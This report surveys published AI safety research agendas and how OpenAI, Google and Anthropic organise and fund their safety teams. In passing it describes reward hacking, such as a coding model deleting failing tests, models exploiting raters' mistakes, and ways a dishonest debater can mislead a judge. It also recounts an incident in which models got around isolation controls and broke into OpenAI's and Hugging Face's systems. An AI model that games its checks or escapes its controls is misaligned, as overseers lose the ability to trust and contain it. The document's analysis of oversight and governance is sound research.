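Open Philanthropy focused on the danger that an AI system might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. It described two versions of this danger. In the nearer one, businesses, governments and armies give important work to AI agents of roughly human ability. In the later one, systems far more capable than people defeat today's safety techniques, most of which depend on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers. Open Philanthropy told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to these scenarios.

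Anthropic says it fears mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control, but does not describe how either could happen.

Schmidt Sciences starts from a gap in scientific knowledge. Developers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour emerges, but they have little ability to predict what a model will do in new conditions. For example, a model trained to be helpful may learn to seek the user's approval instead. The two goals lead to similar behaviour during training but different behaviour later. A professor can study this problem without holding any view about catastrophe, which probably widens the pool of applicants.

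### Assumptions about how AI develops

Google DeepMind is the most explicit about its assumptions. It lists five, and each one shapes the plan:

- Developers will keep using current methods, with more compute, more data and better algorithms. Defences therefore have to fit those methods.
- AI ability will not stop at the human level, so people will need help from AI systems to supervise other AI systems.
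- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. The company therefore favours defences that it could put in place at short notice.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would leave little time to react to new problems. Safety research may then have to use AI as well.
- Ability will not jump suddenly without a matching jump in compute or research effort. The company can therefore test its defences on each generation of models and postpone the most distant dangers.

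The last assumption allows very fast progress, provided that the inputs grow fast too. If AI systems increased the amount of research tenfold, ten years of progress might happen in one, and the assumption would still hold.

Given these beliefs, the company was not confident that agent foundations, the kind of mathematical work that MIRI began in 2014, would help soon, so it left this work out of its agenda. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2060 could accept the same threat model and put agent foundations first.

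Open Philanthropy also worried that fundamental research often takes decades to become useful. It saw reason to fund some anyway, because dangerous systems may take many years to arrive, society may decide to slow down, or AI assistants may finish the work that people start. Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences give no dates, so a reader cannot tell whether they would drop a problem that needed 15 years.

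### From a threat to a list of problems

One way to find research problems is to go through the threat model and ask at each step what could stop the harm. Google DeepMind traces misalignment to reward hacking and to learning the wrong goal from correct feedback. It proposes better oversight against reward hacking. Wrong goals may show only in unfamiliar situations, so it proposes training on a wider range of difficult cases. Monitoring and computer security are the fallback if these measures fail. Other research supports several of these defences at once, such as getting models to estimate their own uncertainty or to check with the user before doing anything irreversible.

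Open Philanthropy grouped its areas mostly by the kind of research involved:

- attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses
- studying sophisticated misbehaviour, such as pretending to be aligned
- looking inside models
- building theories that predict a model's behaviour
- two areas that fitted nowhere else

A researcher can quickly find her own field in such a list, but has to read the individual areas to see how they connect to the danger. In a companion guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) gave most areas a motivation, eligibility criteria and example projects. For jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, it accepted only studies of models that competently pursue a forbidden goal. It excluded cases where a model misunderstands or makes things up, because it expected those failures to fade as models improve. For unlearning, which means removing dangerous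 knowledge from a model, a method passes only if attackers who have the model's weights and some of the deleted facts can't recover the rest by any means.

Anthropic worked from the bottom up, asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they thought important and then sorting the answers into categories. This is quick and draws on what working researchers know. But it would miss any problem that none of them thought of, and sorting the answers would not reveal the gap.

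### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

An author can compare problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* explains these criteria for choosing between whole causes, such as malaria and housing. Importance depends on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how little attention and money the problem already receives. Cancer, for instance, causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding, or roughly 12 times as much per death. Tractability depends on whether more funding could produce significant progress.

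Multiplying the three together gives the marginal value of a donation, meaning the good done by the next dollar:

good per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved by 1% more funding) × (percentage increase in funding per extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness. Suppose one problem receives $1 million a year and another receives $50 million. An extra $1 million doubles the funding of the first and adds 2% to the second. If the problems are equally important and equally tractable, the money does 50 times as much good in the first. The problems are rarely equal, because people may neglect a problem when they can't see how to start on it.

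Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to give more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, since a problem that looks hopeless in the second year may look solvable in the fifth. It will also work in a crowded field if it can find an overlooked gap.

These numbers are rarely available for safety research. Importance depends on a disputed threat model, and developers don't publish what they spend on each problem. None of the four agendas scores its problems. But an author can write a paragraph on each test for each problem, which at least lets others criticise the reasoning. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team does this for projects it might start itself, interviewing outside experts as it does so, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers.

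The published agendas show some signs that these tests were applied. Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding the concepts inside a model by splitting its internal activity into many simpler components. So many people were already improving that tool that one more would have added little. Google DeepMind favours areas that already have experimental support or that seem necessary for reducing risk. Neglectedness matters less to a developer, which needs working oversight for its own models however many other people are studying the subject.

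The tests can also conflict. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would work on systems much more capable than people, and that the remaining obstacles probably called for fundamental research. Yet it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning such systems and advised applicants with other options to avoid the topic. It considered the problem very important, and the problem is surely neglected, so doubts about tractability probably explain the choice. The choice has a practical defence, since speculative proposals are hard to judge and a funder that invites them may receive many bad ones. Still, Coefficient Giving has learned to distrust this kind of early dismissal in other fields.

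### Choosing a format

Open Philanthropy roughly ranked its research areas. It starred eight it was especially eager to fund, put a dagger on three where it would be hard to persuade, and left ten unmarked. This suits a funder that has to reject some applicants, because they can adjust their plans before they write a proposal.

Google DeepMind wrote a staged plan, with some defences included in case earlier ones fail. A plan like this works best for an organisation that controls all the stages. Anthropic called its list "a tasting menu" and did not rank the items. It said it was not offering coordination or research support, so it had no budget to divide.

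In its call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences (2026) combined open questions with a list of exclusions. Applicants did not have to answer any of the questions exactly, but the funder would not consider policy work, product engineering, filters placed around models, or tests of dangerous abilities that require a security clearance. Exclusions take little effort to write and save applicants weeks. Schmidt Sciences also warned that proposals without a core focus would be uncompetitive and urged applicants to pursue a few questions deeply.

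| Agenda | Starting threat | How it groups problems | Format | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI systems with unintended goals | By kind of research | Roughly ranked list | Researchers who win a grant |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Hostile users and misaligned models | By the point where a defence acts | Staged plan | Mostly the company's staff |
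| Anthropic | Mass loss of life or permanent loss of control | By topic | Open menu | Outsiders with their own funding |
| Schmidt Sciences | Behaviour that nobody can predict in new conditions | By scientific question | Questions and exclusions | Universities and nonprofits |

### What would change the list

Google DeepMind considered two ways its assumption about current methods could prove false, either of which could be checked in 2030. If progress stalled, much of its research would lose relevance, but little harm would follow because the danger would also shrink. If a different way of building AI replaced the current one, many of its plans would no longer be appropriate and it would have to rethink its approach.

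The other three organisations are vaguer about what would change their agendas. Open Philanthropy expected its priorities to change but did not list the events that would change them. Schmidt Sciences dated its agenda to a single year, which at least forces a review. Checking an agenda against its results is a separate task, and it is easier if authors write down in advance what they expect to find.

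### One problem in four agendas

All four agendas include the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. This grew out of the scalable oversight problem posed in 2016 and DeepMind's 2018 proposal to train assistants that help people judge long novels.

Google DeepMind aims for a person's feedback on an AI system's answer to be as good as if the person understood all the system's reasons for giving it and had unlimited time to reflect. Its example is a contract several thousand pages long, which would take expert lawyers a very long time to check. A second AI system could search the contract for flaws and show a person the few lines that matter. In a method called debate, two copies of a system point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge.

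Debate works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to expose one. There is some mathematical support for this hope. In an idealised setting, a judge with limited time can settle a question by following one line of argument, even though the tree of all possible arguments is exponentially larger. But a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller claims so that one is wrong but neither debater knows which, and the honest debater can then only guess where the error is.

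Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In one that Google DeepMind cites, training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. In another, when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking a weaker model the question directly.

Google DeepMind nevertheless planned to focus most heavily on debate, since a developer that may have to train superhuman systems by 2030 cannot pursue every approach. Theorists can study debate before such systems exist, and current models can already take part in experiments. The company had less faith in training a strong model on weak feedback and relying on it to generalise well, because it did not think researchers could control that process well enough.

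Anthropic describes the problem using R, the reward that training gives an answer, and R*, the reward the answer deserves. Suppose a plain, correct answer has R* = 1 but R = 0.8, because reviewers find it dull, while a persuasive wrong answer has R* = 0 but R = 0.9. Training on R then favours the wrong answer. A model that can predict the difference, R − R*, can exploit it systematically, as a clever student learns which wrong answers a weaker teacher will mark as right.

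Anthropic then sets several approaches side by side without choosing between them:

- using AI assistants to turn R into a better approximation of R*
- training a strong model on a weak model's feedback, as in an experiment that trained GPT-4 with labels from the much older GPT-2
- training on easy tasks and checking whether the skill carries over to hard ones
- finding signs that a model is answering honestly, even when nobody can check the answer

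It also suggests testbeds in which researchers start from a known R*. An outsider can build one with a fairly small model, which may be why a list for outsiders presents the problem this way.

Open Philanthropy asked for evidence that models learn to exploit the mistakes of the people who rate them, and it excluded projects in which a model only fools a program trained to imitate those people. It preferred realistic experiments in which the model ends up producing very bad work that still gets high ratings. Earlier research had found that reviewers miss many errors in text written by models, including critical ones, and preliminary evidence suggested that training teaches models to take advantage of this. A grantee could run such a study in a year or two without access to a developer's training system.

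Open Philanthropy did not star the topic. It did star control evaluations, which are part of AI control (research on containing models that may be untrustworthy), and it invited applicants to test debate there as well.

Schmidt Sciences refers readers to Google DeepMind's overview of the methods and asks when they succeed and when they fail. It also asks how human biases affect each method, whether AI judges have similar biases, and which tasks are hard to do but easy to check. The last question tests an assumption behind Leike and colleagues' 2018 plan. Schmidt Sciences noted that most of the work so far was theoretical and that models had only now become capable enough for useful experiments. An academic can publish a finding that debate fails under certain conditions and call the project a success, which is harder for a team whose training plan depends on debate.

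### Who gets consulted, and why they publish

All four organisations relied mainly on researchers. Google DeepMind thanked colleagues for their comments. Anthropic drew on one of its own teams and thanked two people for feedback. Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers, while Schmidt Sciences mentions unnamed experts from universities, industry and nonprofits. Coefficient Giving usually does long literature reviews and talks to many outsiders when drafting its calls, according to MATS. Some consultations are wider, such as the one for the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of priorities that scientists from several countries drew up together.

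A funder's list is an offer to pay, so it needs conditions that applicants can meet and reviewers can check. A developer's plan has to fit the company's own training process, and it can include work that would make no sense as a separate grant. These differences affect how the lists treat interpretability. Open Philanthropy devoted seven of its 21 areas to model transparency. For practical applications, it required grantees to compare their results with the best methods that ignore a model's internals, because interpretability had seldom beaten them. Google DeepMind said that interpretability needed more basic science before it could support the company's main defences. Anthropic, which has a large interpretability effort, referred readers to that team's blog and asked outsiders for other approaches, such as studying how a model's personality affects its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.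 Schmidt Sciences excluded projects that were only about interpretability and ran a separate pilot for them, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and reducing deception, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability* (2026).

Funders publish lists of the research they want so that they can reach people they don't know. Open Philanthropy encouraged researchers who had barely thought about safety to send a 300-word expression of interest, and described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand. But a public list attracts only the projects that people think to propose. After Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed in January 2026, the funder's staff began spending more time finding and filling gaps themselves.

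Google DeepMind published its research agenda because it hoped to build agreement on standards, since a criminal blocked by one company's safeguards can switch to a less careful company's model. Anthropic published its own because it wanted progress on problems that it lacked the capacity to pursue. Both companies probably also gain recruits and a reputation for taking safety seriously, so publication alone is weak evidence that a company will carry out its plan.

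### How agendas go wrong

Some agendas list research areas without ranking them. Nearly any researcher can find her existing work in such a list, and nobody can tell which items the author would drop if the budget halved. This does little harm in Anthropic's list, which doesn't allocate funding. In a funder's call for proposals, it leaves the choice of priorities to the reviewers, where applicants can't see it. Open Philanthropy did rank its areas, but only loosely, since it starred more than a third of them.

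Other agendas list problems that suit the organisation's existing staff. A reader can check for this by comparing the agenda's headings with the staff directory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Google DeepMind teams for amplified oversight, interpretability, risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control, which closely match the main parts of the company's plan. The match may be harmless, because a company with a good plan would organise its staff around it. Knowing when the teams formed would help to show whether the plan or the teams came first. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. It is more reassuring when an agenda includes a problem that nobody at the organisation works on yet and for which it is trying to hire.

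An agenda can also invite outsiders to work on problems that only AI developers can study. This happens when an example project depends on private models, training records or users' conversations. Open Philanthropy suggested searching real use of AI agents for inputs that accidentally trigger misbehaviour, but acknowledged that finding enough data would be the challenge, and developers hold most of that data. Schmidt Sciences asks why the safety measures in the most advanced systems still fail, but an academic usually can't see all of those measures. The funder offers computing resources, software engineers and credits for paid access to models, which help with cost but don't give researchers access to the inside of a closed model.

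New models can make an agenda's assumptions out of date. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said that AI agents still failed at many tasks that an expert finishes in a day. METR (2026), an external evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Open Philanthropy's nearer scenario has therefore largely happened, which strengthens the case for work on its later one. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that AI systems posed no catastrophic risk, mainly because they lacked the necessary abilities, but in April 2026 it held back Mythos because of what the model could do to computer networks.

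Google DeepMind postponed work on goal drift, the possibility that a model's goals change as it learns new concepts while in use, partly because models were still poor at learning from a few examples. It cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that skill and said that the company should keep watching it, which made it easier to notice when this reason stopped holding. On the second version of the test, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The company now has grounds to reopen the question, although solving puzzles does not show that a model's goals drift. Google DeepMind also had another reason for postponing the work, that current designs limit how much step-by-step reasoning a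 model can do.

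## Organising safety research inside a developer

A developer with a research agenda has to assign the work, decide whom the researchers report to and supply them with compute. Executives can change these arrangements quickly and privately, so the public often learns of changes through leaked memos and resignations. OpenAI has the fullest public record because it has reorganised its safety teams every year since 2023 and reporters have covered most of the changes.

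Safety staff at developers do two jobs that outsiders often confuse. Some research how to make models behave better, or why they behave as they do. Others test a particular model for dangerous abilities, judge whether its safeguards are good enough and report their findings to executives. The researchers mostly need early access to models and plenty of compute, while the testers need enough time with the finished model and a senior person who will listen to bad news.

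### Reporting lines and the power to delay a release

A developer can put its safety staff in a separate division with its own head, or in the teams that train the models, where they report to those teams' managers. It can also split them between the two.

The head of a separate safety division still has to report to someone, and each option has a drawback. A chief executive can settle disputes between safety and product teams but has little time for them. A chief research officer understands the technical arguments but is also responsible for building the next model. A head of policy isn't responsible for shipping models but has to defend the company to governments. Board members are the most independent but know the least about daily work.

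Safety staff can rarely stop a release themselves. Under OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The framework has two risk levels, High and Critical. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

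Under these rules, the safety reviewers' influence depends on what reaches the committee. If a manager can soften their findings before then, the board won't know when to use its authority to delay a release.

### The case for a separate team

Suppose a tester finds, four days before a launch, that a new model gives novices usable help with growing a dangerous bacterium, and fixing the filter will take three weeks. If she reports to the manager responsible for the launch date, she has to ask the person who writes her annual review to delay the launch. If she reports to a head of safety who isn't responsible for launches, that person can take the finding to the chief executive.

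Banks faced a similar problem with the people who approve risky loans. International banking standards now call for large banks to have a chief risk officer who is independent of the business lines and has direct access to the board. The comparison supports separating safety checkers from the teams they check, but it is less relevant to safety research, since risk officers aren't expected to develop new kinds of loan.

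Some safety researchers have reason to want their own division because they study systems that don't exist yet, such as models too capable for people to supervise. No product team needs the results this quarter, and a product manager who has to choose between that research and fixing a bug that affects customers will usually fix the bug. A separate division with its own budget can protect long-range work, at least while the chief executive supports it.

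Separating safety research from model development also has drawbacks. Evaluators outside the model teams may first see a model when training is over and changes are expensive. Engineers may come to regard safety as somebody else's job, and a small safety division is easy to close.

### The case for working inside the model teams

Training determines much of a model's behaviour. Suppose a coding model earns reward whenever its tests pass, and it starts deleting failing tests. A safety researcher who works with the training team could notice this in the first week and change the reward, while a separate team might find it two months later and have to choose between retraining the model and adding a monitor.

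OpenAI's executives have made this case by citing the pace of model development. In a July 2026 memo obtained by WIRED, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that demands on safety were rising because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles were much shorter. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a safety team that starts work after training may never catch up.

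The same facts also support having a separate team. Short release cycles put managers under the most pressure to approve a model without proper checks, and that is when a reviewer who reports to them is least able to object. Safety researchers in a model team may also end up working on whatever the product needs, such as making the model refuse fewer harmless requests. This work is useful, but it can leave little time for problems that customers don't notice.

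A sensible arrangement places most safety researchers in the model teams and keeps the people who test finished models separate. The head of safety could write the researchers' performance reviews and decide their promotions, so that raising a problem does not hurt their careers. The testers could have a fixed minimum number of days with each finished model and send their findings to the board committee unedited. Giving researchers two managers causes friction, and a fixed testing period will sometimes delay a harmless model. A developer that accepts neither drawback has probably chosen to integrate safety research into its model teams, whatever its organisation chart shows.

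### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had helped write DeepMind's 2018 plan for training assistants to help people judge AI systems. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. By the end of 2023 it was one of three safety teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on the safe deployment of current models, and Preparedness tested models for catastrophic risks.

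OpenAI's Superalignment research team ran the experiment that trained GPT-4 on GPT-2's labels. OpenAI also promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work over four years, a commitment of resources that no safety team had received before.

The wording of OpenAI's July 2023 compute pledge supports at least two amounts much smaller than a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever use, which is what many people took it to mean. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total doubled every year, a rate invented to keep the sums easy. A fifth of the July 2023 total is 20 units. OpenAI could have met the pledge by supplying 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in all, at 5 a year.

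| Year | Company's total | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if the team gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% |

A fifth of all OpenAI's compute over the four years would have been 300 units. The two readings in the table give 80 and 20, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team a fifteenth of what many people expected.

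In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. A few days later Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", The Verge reported, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI closed the team the same week. That month, people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that the team's share of compute never came close to 20%.

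Accounts from unhappy former colleagues and unnamed people are imperfect evidence. A published figure for what the team had received would have settled the matter, but the pledge did not require one. It also set no amount for any particular year and gave outsiders no way to check whether the company was keeping it. Leike and Sutskever were among the company's most senior researchers, and Sutskever had sat on its board. If they could not get what the company had promised, a less prominent team leader would have had little chance.

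Other staff left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on safety issues related to AGI and only about 16 remained by August. He described them as giving up individually. This is one former employee's count and depends on who is considered to work on AGI safety, but it suggests that closing the team led more people to leave than just its leaders.

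### OpenAI's teams after 2024

| OpenAI team | Job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on aligning systems smarter than people | OpenAI closed it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 and moved its work to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Accounts differ | OpenAI closed it in February 2026 |
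| Safety Systems | Safe deployment of current models | Its head left in July 2026, and it now answers to a vice president of research and safety |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported its closure at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Outsiders can learn little from OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team had six or seven people, according to Çıtak (2026), and OpenAI said they would do similar work in other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and later left the company. In the TechCrunch story *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) described it as a team for keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. But Ftrain quoted a version of the same story in which the team's job was to explain the company's mission to the public and its own staff. If the second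 description is right, OpenAI closed a small communications group. Commentators who count it among closed safety teams are relying heavily on its name.

The July 2026 change affected far more people. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026, Wired) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation meant to integrate safety with research. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, added that Glaese reports to Chen and argued that this structure mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left.

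That argument is largely right about the checkers. Under this arrangement, a tester who wants to delay a model has to persuade Jain, then Glaese, then Chen, and the last two are also responsible for research progress. The change may even help the researchers, because Glaese was already head of alignment and they now have a boss who both knows their subject and has authority over research. Heidecke's work had been close to model training for years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, listed model alignment and reward systems based on written rules among his responsibilities. She also counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, which suggests the first attempt did not settle the matter.

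### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which did the checking, changed leaders repeatedly. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI reassigned him the following year. A successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on a team that builds healthcare applications. OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that it had by then consolidated governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, and in July Agarwal left the company.

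OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests that month, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was an unreleased internal research model.

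A rule about releases could not have prevented this incident, because it did not involve a release. Reviewers who see a model only before launch would have been too late. They also need some authority over training and internal testing, where OpenAI's framework requires safeguards only at the Critical level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune that OpenAI needed to explain itself if the incident did not count as Critical. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe break-in, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Someone inside OpenAI had to decide whether the incident met the threshold, and that decision would determine how much the company had to restrict its own research.

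In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026), summarising the report for Engadget in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, wrote that senior staff in separate teams had taken over biological and cyber risks. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

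The two accounts largely agree on the facts. According to the Italian news agency Adnkronos, whose *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* summarises the Financial Times report, Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves. He is presumably the self-improvement leader in OpenAI's statement. He therefore seems to have gone from leading the whole subject to leading a third of it, while Jain, who also runs the rest of safety, is responsible for combining the parts.

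Who combines the findings on a model into a single judgement matters more than whether the people who do this work still form a team, which is mostly a question of words. The July incident shows why somebody should combine them. It was a cybersecurity test, but the models also pursued their task in ways that OpenAI itself called misaligned. A cyber specialist might report that the model is good at hacking and a colleague that it ignores limits, and each finding is worse in light of the other. OpenAI's arrangement can work if Jain has the time and staff to connect such findings, but the company has not shown that she does.

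Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions in passing that OpenAI paused some training after discovering the hack. Someone there can therefore halt training when the evidence is embarrassing enough, though it isn't clear whether a safety leader made the decision.

A long New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, took a harsher view of the whole record, concluding from hundreds of pages of internal documents that OpenAI had abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew. The evidence includes memos that Sutskever compiled and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor. Both men had fallen out with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so their notes are valuable as records made at the time but less reliable as judgements of his motives.

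Departures alone don't show whether a company keeps weakening its safety work or constantly reorganises everything. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in a summer when senior executives were also leaving other parts of the company. But instability harms a team that does safety checks even when nobody intends it, because a new head needs months to learn which results to distrust and which executives will listen.

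### Google's responsibility team

In late August 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Google would move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September (*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*). Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy for the whole company. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

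The team is now separate from the people who build the models, a separation some people argue for, but it has joined the people who present Google's case to governments. If it found that a new model was unusually good at breaking into networks while Google was trying to persuade legislators that its models need no new rules, its new managers would have a reason to want the finding kept quiet or worded gently. They would also have a reason to want it early, because a scandal would damage their work more than a delay would.

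The move probably leaves Google DeepMind's technical research on oversight and interpretability where it was. If so, Google has kept its researchers close to the models and moved some of its reviewers further away, as in the mix described above. The value of this arrangement depends on whether the reviewers keep their access to unreleased models. Google could lower the risk by letting the team's head report findings directly to Google DeepMind's leadership and to a board committee.

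### Anthropic's teams

Anthropic spreads its safety research across several teams. Alignment Science, which produced the company's 2025 list of problems for outside researchers, tests for misaligned behaviour and tries to correct it. Leike joined Anthropic to work on alignment soon after leaving OpenAI. A separate Interpretability team announced in December 2026 that it would shift towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. The Frontier Red Team probes models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. In 2025 it sat in the company's policy division under a co-founder, Jack Clark, and Google later adopted a similar arrangement.

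The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to jointly make the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient for a release. But the first two people to hold the officer's post were both co-founders with senior research jobs, so it has not been independent of model building in the way that a bank's chief risk officer is independent of lending.

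Anthropic's structure has lasted several years without a public break like the one that ended Superalignment. People who left OpenAI partly over safety founded the company, so its leaders and safety staff may disagree less. That helps while it lasts, but outsiders have therefore seldom seen what happens when they do disagree. The company's largest public quarrel of this kind came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

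Anthropic's safety staff now also have to oversee AI agents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One automated monitor screens every action before it happens. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor reviews records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers.

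A small group can manage fifty cases a week. Its influence depends on whether it can halt another team's agents while it investigates, much as a checker's depends on whether she can delay a launch.

### What Anthropic's 6% measures

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research and development that AI agents carried out.

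The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research compute. That excludes the compute that runs Claude for customers, so the share of all Anthropic's compute must be lower. Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Ghaffary's article described the money as going to "safety monitoring", which is too narrow. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, for Reuters, reported that when compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. That makes the figure conservative, as the company claims, but few projects help both exactly equally, so whoever sorts the projects still has to make the hard decisions.

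The two percentages together limit how much research compute the agents can be using. If agents use a fraction *a* of the research compute, and the safety share of the rest is *h*, then

6% = 12% × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*)

Since *h* can't be less than zero, *a* can't be more than one half. Anthropic also reported that Claude leads 26% of its research and development work. If the agents' share of the compute were also 26%, *h* would be about 4%. Nobody outside the company knows whether the two shares match, and they may not, because a task that takes a person a week may need very little compute.

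Agents seem to devote about three times as large a share of their compute to safety as people do. Anthropic may be deliberately assigning them safety problems. A more mundane explanation is that people launch the giant training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and count almost entirely as capability work. Infobae also reported that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models.

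### A rough figure in dollars

Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $354 million, or some $59 million a month. The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- All of the $5.9 billion paid for compute that Anthropic would class as research and development. Internal use probably includes staff in sales or finance using Claude, which would not qualify. If a fifth of the money fell outside, the estimate would drop to about $283 million.
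- One week in July represents the previous six months. A week with a very large training run would show a smaller safety share than a week without one.
- Safety teams use chips that cost as much per hour as everyone else's. If they get older machines, the true cost is lower.
- Work that serves safety and capability equally counts for nothing. If it took up another 4% of research compute and half of it counted as safety, the share would rise to 8% and the estimate to about $470 million.

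A fair estimate of spending on compute for the half-year seems to be $250 million to $500 million, excluding salaries. Even the low end is several times the roughly $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered outside researchers in its five-month call in 2025. Business Today reported Anthropic's caution that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on machines. A mathematician who works on debate, for example, may use almost no compute.

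Whether 6% is enough depends on what the money could have achieved, which a percentage doesn't measure. For comparison, *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, proposes a rule requiring a developer to devote, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research that outsiders can inspect. These minimums add up to 95%, so they must be shares of the company's total compute, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

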